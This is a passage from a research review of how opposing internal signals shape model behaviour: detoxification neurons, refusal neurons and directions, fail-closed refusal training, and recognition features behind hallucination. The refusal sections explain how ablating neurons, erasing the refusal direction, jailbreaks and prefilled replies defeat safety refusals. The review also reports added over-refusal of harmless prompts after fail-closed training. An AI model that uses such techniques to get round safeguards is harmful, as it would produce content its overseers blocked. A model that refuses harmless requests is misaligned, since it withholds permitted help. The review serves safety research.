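Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved against toxicity into four groups, based on whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. Negative activations are common because inactive neurons in these models output a small negative number instead of zero. A negative activation reverses the value vector, so an inactive neuron with a toxic value vector pushes slightly against toxicity.

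| Value vector | Activation | Effect before DPO | Change under DPO | Share in Llama-3.1-8B | Share in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | positive | toward toxicity | weaker | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Anti-toxic | negative | toward toxicity | weaker | 25.5% | 50.9% |
| Toxic | negative | against toxicity | stronger | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Anti-toxic | positive | against toxicity | stronger | 24.6% | 3.2% |

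Patching all four groups of neurons in Llama lowered toxicity to 0.278, a drop about 85% as large as DPO's.

The sizes of the groups are less informative. Half of Llama's neurons have negative activations, so if value vectors point toward and away from toxicity equally often, each group should hold about a quarter of the neurons, and each does. In GPT-2 Medium, 87% of neurons have negative activations, and the two groups with negative activations make up 90% of the total. The groups seem to reflect the possible ways a neuron can move against toxicity rather than a division of labor that training created.

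### Whether training balances the two sides

Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing opposing shifts. The near-even split is weak evidence for that, since small random shifts would also send about half of the neurons each way. The departure from half is better evidence that training had an effect. If each neuron's direction were a coin flip, Gemma's 51.75% would be 17 standard deviations from the expected half, and GPT-2 Medium's 58.5% would be 53. Neurons do not shift independently, so these figures exaggerate the certainty, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

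The counts also give a rough estimate of how much cancels. If movements in both directions average the same size, the condition number of the change is 1 divided by the difference between the two shares. For Llama, this is 1 / (0.530 − 0.470), or about 17. If the changes instead follow a bell curve centered slightly toward less toxicity, the estimate is about 11. The table gives both estimates for each model and toxicity scores from the revised paper, in which GPT-2 Medium starts at 0.545.

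| Model | Neurons moving against toxicity | Estimated condition number | Original toxicity | After DPO | Patching only neurons that moved against | Patching only neurons that moved toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 58.5% | 4 to 6 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 11 to 17 | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.8% | 18 to 29 | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
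| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 16 to 25 | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

These condition numbers describe the change DPO made, not the model's overall tendency toward toxic text. They would be lower if the movements away from toxicity were larger on average than those toward it.

The last two columns show tests of whether the opposition is real. Patching only the neurons that moved toward toxicity raised it, although in GPT-2 Medium this also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. If these neurons limit DPO's effect, leaving them out should reduce toxicity more than DPO does. It did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral but not in Llama or Gemma. The Mistral result is less certain because the paper gives two different scores for Mistral after DPO.

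Several other results suggest that most of the shifts are close to random. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and how toxic its value vector is (0.001 to 0.004), and they call the shifts "largely random". This seems to conflict with the imbalance in the counts, probably because a few neurons with very large shifts dominate the correlation and hide a slight tendency among the rest.

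The choice of a single toxicity direction also matters. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, for different kinds of offensive language, 74.3% of neurons moved toward toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. This is close to the 75% expected by chance if each neuron were equally likely to move either way along each direction, independently of the other two.

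Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found one pattern that pure randomness would not produce. After DPO, activations had changed most in the neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. The size of a shift therefore depends on the neuron's role, even if its direction is close to a coin flip. (These neurons may simply respond more to toxic text, so that any disturbance would show up there.)

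The evidence supports a slight overall push against toxicity among many shifts with no consistent direction. It does not show that training created a balance between opposing groups of neurons. A useful control would be to train a model for equally long on preferences unrelated to toxicity and check whether its neurons also split about evenly between raising and lowering toxicity.

### Random errors and consistent pushes

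Yang and colleagues warn that because DPO spreads its effect so thinly, small disruptions anywhere in a model could bring toxicity back. One of their experiments suggests that whether it returns depends on the kind of disruption. In each original model, they changed the activations of just over half of the neurons by 1%, always in the direction that lowers toxicity. All four models ended up no more toxic than their DPO-trained versions, with some loss on a measure of text quality.

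In Llama, this edit involved about 252,000 neurons. If the same changes had taken random directions, their sum would typically have been about 500 times smaller, assuming each neuron contributes equally. Independent errors of 10% in every activation would then change toxicity by only about 2% of the DPO effect, which is the advantage of many small parts described earlier. A condition number of 17 or 29 therefore poses little danger here, as long as the errors are mostly independent.

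A consistent push toward toxicity is much more dangerous, because DPO's average shift against toxicity is small compared with the individual shifts. On the bell-curve estimate, it is only 4% to 21% of their typical spread. Further training that moved every neuron back by that average amount would erase the whole benefit.

### What happens after further training or compression

Sepahvand and colleagues used DPO to detoxify GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B, training on the same kind of paired data as Lee and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the detoxified models and measured toxicity again.

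| Toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| After DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| After fine-tuning on non-toxic examples | 0.237 | 0.304 |

In GPT-2 Medium, ten toxic examples undid 46% of the improvement, while non-toxic examples undid less than 5%. This is consistent with the direction of a disturbance mattering more than its presence. Gemma lost 25% of the improvement in both cases, which would suggest that disturbances weaken it regardless of direction. However, Gemma's two results match to three decimal places on both of the paper's toxicity tests, so they may not be separate measurements.

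The small size of DPO's weight changes could also explain the loss. Sepahvand and colleagues' method makes larger changes and concentrates them on toxic words. In the same ten-example test, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.294, a loss of 29% of its improvement, compared with 46% after DPO. They link this durability to the larger weight changes. But their method also differs from DPO in what it trains the model to do, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the changes' size from the effect of their arrangement.

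No one appears to have quantized or pruned these DPO-detoxified models and measured their toxicity again. DPO's weight changes are small enough that rounding might erase some of them, which is a separate risk from cancellation. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which tested compressed versions of two other models, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on example replies without DPO. Quantization mostly preserved their toxicity levels. The crudest pruning method reduced toxicity almost to zero, but only because the output was no longer language.

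Compression can also lower toxicity without such a complete breakdown. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model's toxicity score fell from 88.9 to 76.6 at 4 bits and 52.4 at 3 bits under one rounding method, but only to 87.0 at 4 bits under another. Light pruning sometimes raises toxicity instead. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the score for Llama-2-7B-chat rose from about 0.0075 to 0.044 when a fifth of the model was pruned. Scores were lower at heavier pruning, but this may reflect degraded text. A test on the DPO models would therefore have to measure fluency along with toxicity and include the original model under the same compression. Otherwise a low score could mean either that detoxification survived or that the model could no longer write properly.

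### Neurons that push two risks in opposite directions

Opposition can also occur between two behaviors. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that raise one risk while lowering another. They estimated each neuron's influence by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of a risky answer. For each risk, they kept roughly the most influential 0.1% of neurons.

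In a Mistral model, 26 of these neurons pushed fairness and privacy risks in opposite directions, and 19 did the same for fairness and safety. Two random selections of this size would share less than one neuron on average. But some of the overlap may come from neurons that influence almost any answer, and the conflicting neurons never made up more than 10% of those selected for a risk.

The behavioral side effects were sometimes large. A Mistral model that DPO had made less gender-biased revealed private email addresses 71% more often than before and complied with harmful requests about 9% more often. A Llama-2 model detoxified with DPO made 26% fewer errors in recognizing stereotypes, but its judgments about privacy moved 21% further from people's. Its leakage of email addresses did not change significantly.

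Meng and colleagues attribute such side effects to the conflicting neurons, mainly because the neurons' activations usually changed in the direction that matched the behavior change. The directions matched for both fairness and privacy in four of the five safety defenses. If each match were a coin flip, at least four of five would match about 19% of the time for a single risk, so this evidence is suggestive at most. In the detoxified Llama-2, the neurons' activations showed no clear direction for fairness.

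If the explanation is right, this opposition is dangerous in a different way from a small difference between large contributions. Random errors may do no harm, but training that changes a shared neuron to reduce one risk will raise the other unless different neurons compensate. The second behavior would then shift consistently, and a test of the first behavior alone would not detect it.

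## Refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B and the search for backup mechanisms

Refusal seems more likely than name prediction or reduced toxicity to be a balance between two strong tendencies. Pretraining teaches a model to continue almost any text, including a dangerous request, and safety training then teaches it to decline such requests. Researchers have looked for the components behind refusal and for backups that take over when those components fail, and have reached quite different conclusions about how much protection remains.

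### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that separated the two kinds of instruction and largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

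Arditi and colleagues gave each reply a refusal score, based on whether it contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score from a second model trained to detect harmful content. The two scores can differ, because a reply may lack the stock phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Erasing the direction lowered both scores, so it changed the content of the replies as well as their phrasing.

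Later work found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes findings that whole families of directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and on a model's limited abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but all shared a common core.

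Finding several refusal directions might mean that refusal has backups, but the directions might also be different ways of reaching the same mechanism. To tell which is true, researchers have to disable one part and check whether the others still produce refusals.

### The score gap and the fifty neurons

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, traced refusal to individual neurons in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. They measured it with a score gap at the first word of the reply:

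score gap = average score of refusing words − average score of complying words

The refusing words include "Sorry" and "I", and the complying words include "Sure" and "Here". The gap is the margin m from earlier, averaged over several words of each kind. Its sign matched the actual reply on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families, but these models refuse most harmful prompts, so always guessing "refusal" would also do well.

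To find the neurons behind the gap, the researchers altered each request slightly and calculated

signed importance = effect of one unit of activation on the gap × change in activation

For example, suppose each unit of a neuron's activation raises the gap by 0.05, and the alteration lowers that activation by 10. The neuron's importance is −0.5, meaning that the alteration reduces its support for refusal by half a point. Leaving out the effect per unit of activation gives a much worse ranking. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons only by how strongly they responded, removing the top 50 had less effect than removing the top 10, because some of the additional neurons had the opposite effect.

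The researchers used the signed ranking to select 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons, nearly all of them in the last fifth of the network. Removing these neurons lowered the gap by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 harmful prompts not used in the selection, removing the selected neurons lowered the gap by 57%. Setting these neurons to the activations they have on harmful prompts also made the model refuse all six harmless requests in the test.

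This concentration does not necessarily make refusal sensitive to random damage. Deleting a tenth of all neurons at random would remove about five of the 50. If the 50 contribute equally, losing those five would shrink the gap by about 6%, in addition to any reduction from the other deleted neurons.

Both groups of neurons in what Liu and colleagues call a "push-pull" arrangement, 22 gatekeepers and 28 amplifiers, favor refusal. The gatekeepers' output weights raise the gap and the amplifiers' output weights lower it, but an amplifier with a negative activation supports refusal, just as inactive neurons with toxic value vectors pushed against toxicity. The researchers' list of the 20 most important neurons fits this reading, since it contains both types and the altered requests reduced the support for refusal from every neuron on it. Removing both groups together also lowered the gap by an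 amount within 12.6% of the sum of the two separate drops.

### How strong is the opponent?

According to Liu and colleagues, these neurons oppose the model's pretrained tendency to comply, which reaches the output without passing through them. The researchers call this arrangement an opposition circuit. It forms when safety training works against a tendency from pretraining and the resistance is concentrated in a few neurons. Removing those neurons should let the tendency return.

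They did not measure that tendency directly, but one of their larger ablations allows a rough estimate. Removing the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons lowered the gap by 120%, which reversed its sign. If the original gap is 1, those neurons contributed 1.2 and everything else contributed −0.2. The condition number is (1.2 + 0.2) / 1, or 1.4. The true value could be higher, because contributions within each group may also cancel. Still, the estimate is similar to the mild opposition in the name task and far below the 9 in the worked example. When only the first 50 neurons were removed, the rest of the model still favored refusal on average.

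A comparison of a Qwen model before and after safety training raises another difficulty, because the gap rose from about +4 to +16. On this measure, training strengthened an existing lean toward refusal. Liu and colleagues think that the existing lean may come from filtered pretraining data. The zero point is somewhat arbitrary, since "I" also opens many replies that are not refusals, so +4 does not prove that the original model would have refused, but it is hard to read as a strong pull toward compliance.

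There is better evidence for opposing neurons in a side result on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B. Removing ten neurons that a different ranking method had selected widened the gap by 32%. These neurons therefore pass the earlier test for real opposition. (Some reasoning models also contain attention heads that suppress refusal, a case discussed later.)

### Eight behaviors compared

Liu and colleagues applied the same method to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B. Removing the selected neurons lowered the gap by 64% for refusal and by 80% for correcting a user's false claim. Removal had no effect on the other six behaviors: choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting step-by-step reasoning, recognizing math, calling tools and writing code.

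They conclude that a few neurons control a behavior only when safety training opposes a pretrained tendency and that opposition runs through neurons rather than attention. The first condition is doubtful as a general rule. Only two behaviors met it, and these are related, since the directions that measure them overlap in all nine models tested. Deciding whether a behavior opposes pretraining also seems to rest on judgment. The paper's summary of the eight behaviors lists tool use as not opposing pretraining, while its text says that it does but runs through attention. A stronger test would label a larger set of behaviors before looking for their neurons.

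In the experiments on false claims, removing one neuron from Qwen3.5-2B changed the answer to one prompt and removing another changed two, but removing both changed five. Liu and colleagues call the neurons cooperative. The same pattern could occur without any interaction between the neurons if the model only narrowly favored its original answers. For example, if an answer leads by 1 and removing either neuron reduces that lead by 0.6, the answer changes only when both are removed.

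The same circuit can also help in one setting and do harm in another. The small model originally abandoned correct answers under pressure on 37% of 30 questions, and removing 20 of these neurons stopped this. But removing ten neurons also stopped it from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had done for about half of 200 prompts. Testing only one of these behaviors would have been misleading.

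### Differences between model families

Removing the 50 selected neurons lowered the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B or in a Gemma-4 model. Liu and colleagues found that the last layer's contribution to the gap, relative to the running state that enters it, accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of ablation across 13 models.

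The zeros for Gemma do not show that its refusal is sturdy, because the method may have picked the wrong neurons. Gemma-2 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the running state, and Liu and colleagues report that their standard calculation selects some wrong neurons in such models. They also suggest that Gemma-2's earlier neurons do support refusal but that attention cancels their contribution before the output. If so, this cancellation would make these neurons matter less to the final decision.

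Other interventions do affect both Gemma generations. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) erased the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, which raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 60%. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of models that accept both images and text, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 123 neurons in Gemma-4-31B whose removal lowered the refusal of directly harmful requests from 98% to 72%.

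Their results also show that Qwen models differ greatly. Removing the neurons that Li and colleagues found lowered refusal by only 8 percentage points in one Qwen model and by 87 in another. Refusal in Qwen3-4B can fairly be called "concentrated" under one method, but that probably isn't true of the whole Qwen family.

The studies also disagree about which weights safety training changes. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after training and found that every weight change above their threshold was in attention. They think training routes requests through existing neurons. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. For one pair, copying all the neuron weights made the recipient refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse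 only 8.

Both results could be right, because the models and their training differed. Many changes that are each too small to pass a threshold can also matter when combined, as they did in the detoxified GPT-2.

Zong and colleagues then copied the neuron weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most useful block at each step. In all six runs, they chose layers 8 to 11 first. These layers are much earlier in the network than the late layers that contain the Qwen3-4B neurons. The middle layers may help determine whether the model refuses, while later neurons produce the wording, but neither study tested that.

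In five of the six runs, adding another block from the safety-trained model lowered refusal at least once. In one run, adding the last block reduced refusals from 24 of 30 prompts to 19. Some blocks might contain components that reduce refusal, but a block may also work badly without its usual neighboring blocks. In a larger test of 100 prompts, the final drop was only from 64 to 61, which could easily be chance.

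### Three harmful answers or twelve lost refusals

How dangerous is a model that has lost its refusal neurons? The answers range from hardly at all to very.

| Study | Model | What the researchers suppressed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, large test | Qwen3-4B | 50 neurons | harmful answers | 3 of 520 |
| Liu and colleagues, small test | Qwen3-4B | 50 neurons | refusals that became compliance | 12 of 14 |
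| Coalson and Hong | Llama-2-7B | refusal direction | harmful answers | 66.5% of 200 |
| Coalson and Hong | Llama-3-8B | refusal direction | harmful answers | 92% of 200 |
| Coalson and Hong | Gemma-2-2B | refusal direction | harmful answers | 91% of 200 |
| Coalson and Hong | Gemma-2-9B | refusal direction | harmful answers | 60% of 200 |

In the large test, removing the 50 neurons changed the form of about 80% of the replies. Most of these (296) changed from a stock refusal to a warning, for example that hacking is illegal and can lead to prison. Only 3 of the 520 replies counted as harmful, and all included disclaimers.

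Liu and colleagues infer that the neurons control a shallow template, with two more robust defenses beneath it. The first is warnings learned in pretraining, which survived the removal of 500 neurons. The second is factual knowledge that the model uses to argue against harmful requests, and none of their ablations eliminated it.

The count of 3 may be too low. Another 96 replies, or 18%, fell into an "unclear" category, and some of these contained the beginning of the requested article or story. If every unclear reply were harmful, the total would be 99 of 520, or 19%.

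The small test used the same 16 prompts the researchers had used to select the neurons. The intact model refused 14 of them, and without the neurons it complied with 12 of those 14. The test stopped each reply at 60 tokens and reported only refusal or compliance, so a warning without a stock refusal may have counted as compliance. The flip rate of 86% supports that reading because it is close to the 80% of replies that changed form in the large test. The same small test on a Llama model also supports it, because some garbled replies counted as compliance there.

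The score gap does not capture this distinction either. After ablation, the gap was still positive on average, which should predict refusal, yet most replies no longer began with a refusal. The gap compares refusing words only with complying words, so it cannot predict how a reply will begin when some other word wins, as in a warning that opens with "Hacking into a government database".

The two counts for Qwen3-4B are therefore probably compatible, because most stock refusals disappeared but few replies became clearly harmful. It is less clear whether the remaining layers are sturdy. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues count 6 or 15 of 16 Qwen replies as compliant, depending on which neurons they removed. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that one neuron was decisive for refusal in each of seven models, including Qwen3-4B.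 They also report that in the Qwen models they could check, this neuron already responded to harmful requests before safety training.

Coalson and Hong's results are harder to reconcile with robust backup mechanisms. An automatic judge rated the content of the replies, so their figures are comparable to the 3 of 520, not the 12 of 14. None of their four models was Qwen3-4B, but differences between model families probably don't fully explain the results, because Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in older Qwen models.

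The difference in interventions probably matters more. Removing 50 neurons removes only their contributions, while erasing a direction removes what every component adds along it, including attention heads and earlier neurons. The warnings that survive the removal of the neurons may depend on the same direction and disappear when it is erased. To settle this, researchers would need to apply both interventions to the same model and have the same judge rate the replies.

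### Looking for backups

If refusal had backups like those in the name task, removing its main neurons should do less damage than their direct contributions suggest. Liu and colleagues made this comparison to check their formula. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted loss was 38.5 points and the measured loss was 37.9, so self-repair made up for only about 0.6 points, or less than 2%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured loss was 11% larger than predicted, so the rest of the network made the damage worse.

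This does not rule out backups elsewhere. Few layers come after the 50 neurons, so few components could respond to their removal. After a failure in an earlier layer, more of the network could compensate.

Li and colleagues looked for backup neurons by repeating their search after switching off the neurons they had already found. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in three successive rounds. Across ten models, the first round accounted for between 38% and 78% of the total. They interpret many of the neurons found later as backups that were undetectable while the main neurons were active.

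A neuron found in a later round could be a dormant backup, or it could have contributed all along and narrowly missed the first round's threshold. The counts would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would take step-by-step experiments like those on GPT-2.

Li and colleagues also found that refusal neurons sometimes control phrasing more than the decision to refuse. They divided the drop in refusals, as scored by a judge, by the drop in stock refusal phrases, and this ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. In the models with the lowest ratios, ablation mainly removed the standard wording and the model still declined. The result was similar in the 520-prompt test of Qwen3-4B. A compressed model tested only for phrases like "I cannot" could therefore appear to have lost far more of its refusal than it had.

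### Training a model to rebuild refusal

Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because one failure leads to harmful answers even though refusal involves several directions. Their alternative is a training method that builds independent mechanisms one after another. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Block this direction, along with all those from earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
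3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The training minimizes

loss = refusal loss + λ × change on harmless prompts

The refusal loss is −log p, summed over the words of a correct refusal, where p is the probability that the partly blocked model gives each word. A word adds 0.69 to the loss if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. The second term, computed with no direction blocked, measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's, and it is zero when they are identical. With λ at 1, both terms have equal weight.

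The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks when tested on a separate set of prompts. They then tested five models against six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. The average share of successful attacks fell from 28% to 1.6%. Four other training defenses averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the difference between 1.6% and 2.1% was not statistically significant.

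| Model | Successful jailbreaks, before and after | Harmful answers with the refusal direction erased, before and after | Harmless but alarming prompts answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2%, 1.0% | 66.5%, 1.5% | 72%, 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9%, 0.5% | 92.0%, 0.0% | 98%, 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9%, 1.1% | 91.0%, 0.0% | 98%, 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5%, 4.6% | 60.0%, 0.0% | 100%, 76% |
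| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5%, 1.1% | not reported | 94%, 96% |

The last column measures over-refusal by counting answers to 50 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. After training, Llama-2-7B refused 13 more of these prompts and Gemma-2-9B refused 12 more, while Qwen2.5-14B refused one fewer. No model's answer rate on ordinary requests fell by more than 2 points. The training data included 200 prompts from the same collection as the 50 in the test, so over-refusal may increase more on unfamiliar prompts of this kind. A lighter version of the training, which adjusts about 5% as many parameters, recovered much of the drop in answers for Gemma-2-9B.

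Each round of training had to block all the earlier directions. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions that the rounds had found from the trained Llama-3-8B, harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round blocked only the newest direction. That model learned several directions that could each cause refusal, but removing them together raised harmful answers to 97%. Several directions therefore don't provide redundancy unless the model learns to refuse without the earlier ones.

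After this training, P in the earlier arithmetic comes from several mechanisms, each large enough to outweigh N when the others fail. The training may also raise P on borderline requests, which could explain some of the over-refusal. It is unclear how the later mechanisms work, because the last five directions in Llama-3-8B were barely active on any of the prompts.

The protection also has gaps. One jailbreak still succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 21.5% of the time. When an attacker could write the opening words of the model's reply, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time even after training. Coalson and Hong tested only models without special training in reasoning.

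They report no tests of the trained models under quantization, ordinary pruning or further fine-tuning. The closest test is an ablation of neurons important for refusal, selected with a score borrowed from pruning. Three of the four original models reached a harmful-answer rate of 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The retrained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before any of them reached that rate. But ordinary pruning uses such scores to keep important neurons and delete the rest, so this test provides little evidence about the effects of compression.

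Redundancy should help if compression destroys one mechanism and spares the others. But rounding the weights disturbs all of them at once, so the benefit would depend on how independent their errors are. The new mechanisms also come from further training of a finished model, and if that training changes the weights only slightly, rounding could erase some of the added protection.

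## Declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a default that recognition switches off

In the cases so far, researchers changed a model by removing components or training it further. Opposing signals can also produce the wrong result in an unmodified model if the question is unusual enough. A well-documented example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, handles questions it doesn't know enough to answer. Declining these questions is a separate behavior from refusing harmful requests, although the replies can sound alike.

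Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess at the next word. When they asked it as a chat assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. Chat training therefore seems to have added something that opposes guessing.

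### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates Claude's neurons with 30 million simpler units called features. Each feature is inactive on most text and often responds to something a person can name, such as Texas.

An attribution graph maps how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A link can also be negative, meaning one feature inhibits another. The researchers drop weak links and manually group features with similar meanings.

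The graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly. The researchers correct its errors with terms they can't interpret, and they copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or weakening features in Claude itself.

### One unknown name and one known name

For the question about Batkin, the graph shows two pathways in competition:

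1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. The pieces of the name, along with a general first-name feature, activate "unknown name" features, which further activate the "can't answer" features.
3. Features for sports push the model to name a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sports features, and the model begins to apologize.

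The model treats a question as unanswerable, and a name as unfamiliar, unless another signal intervenes, so no step in this sequence has to detect that Batkin is unknown.

Michael Jordan's name supplies that signal by activating features specific to Jordan, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. All three kinds of feature inhibit the "can't answer" features. On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features fall to a tenth or less of their level on the Batkin question, and the model answers "Basketball".

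The inhibition happens before the model scores its next word, so little of the signal to decline remains by then on the Jordan question. A tally of contributions to the final scores could therefore give a low condition number even though two strong signals opposed each other earlier in the network.

### Forcing an invented answer or a needless apology

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the strengths of the features. The table uses the probabilities published in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The margin compares the probability of the word that opens an apology with that of the most likely sport, and a positive margin means the model favors declining.

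| Question about | Change | Likeliest first words | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | "I" (opening an apology) 99.7%, chess 0.01% | about 9 |
| Batkin | "known answer" features raised to 5 times their usual strength | chess 51%, "I" 9% | −1.7 |
| Jordan | none | basketball 99.9%, any apology below 0.00001% | below −16 |
| Jordan | "can't answer" features raised to 20 times | "I" 54%, basketball 34% | 0.5 |
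| Jordan | "unknown name" features raised to 20 times | basketball 99% | not reported |

Most of these results fit the graph. Strengthening the recognition signal made the model invent a sport for Batkin, and strengthening the features for declining made it likely to apologize when asked about Jordan. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

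The last row doesn't fit the pattern, because strengthening the "unknown name" features never made the model decline the Jordan question, even at strengths close to those that broke the model. The changes that did work were also far larger than any natural variation in these features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features they found are only part of the mechanism.

A question about a less famous person gave a more gradual result. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and none of the "known answer" features were active. With these features at 5 times their usual strength, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still didn't name one. At 15 times, it made up a book called "The Batson Principle".

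### A familiar name and a wrong paper

The same failure can happen without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not co-write. Several of the recognition features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly, and inhibited the features for declining. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, the features for declining became more active and the model declined.

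In the Karpathy case, the model had information about Karpathy's field, and a longer version of its reply goes on to name a paper he did write. Even the reply after the suppression mentioned his "numerous influential papers" and asked for more context. The case therefore fits poorly with the explanation in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, that such misfires can occur when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The recognition signal seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the first title that comes up is correct.

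An invented example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the default pushes toward declining with a strength of 10, the question pushes toward answering with a strength of 4, and recognition weakens the default by up to 9.

| Name | Default | Removed by recognition | Push to answer | Margin for declining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | declines |
| Famous, fact known | 10 | 9 | 4 | −3 | answers correctly |
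| Famous, fact not known | 10 | 9 | 4 | −3 | invents an answer |

The last two rows have the same margin because recognition responds only to the name. This usually works because a model that knows a name well tends to know the commonly requested facts about it. With an unusual question, the model can know the name but not the answer. The same weights correctly decline the question about Batson and produce the false answer about Karpathy, so the error comes from how the opposing signal responds to the Karpathy question, not from damage to the weights.

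Misplaced recognition always pushes the model toward guessing, whereas random rounding errors have no consistent direction. Storing the weights more precisely wouldn't help. In GPT-2's name task, the suppressing heads responded to the prediction they opposed, but here the opposing signal responds to recognition, which is only a stand-in for knowing the answer.

Further training may not easily fix this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on what a model associates with the subject, as in the Karpathy case, from those that don't. A Llama model trained to refuse on 1,000 examples of the second kind declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the first. Training directly on the first kind raised the 28% only to 33%. The paper attributes this to the internal states behind the first kind of answer, which differ from subject to subject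 and so give training no common pattern to link to refusal.

### Recognition features in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on known entities of all four types and another on unknown entities. For example, "12 Angry Men" activated the first, and the made-up title "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

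When Ferrando and colleagues strongly activated the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions. Activating the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The model already had these features before chat training, so the training probably reused an existing signal for familiarity.

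Later tests cast doubt on how much a single feature matters under normal conditions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the strong activation, which raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

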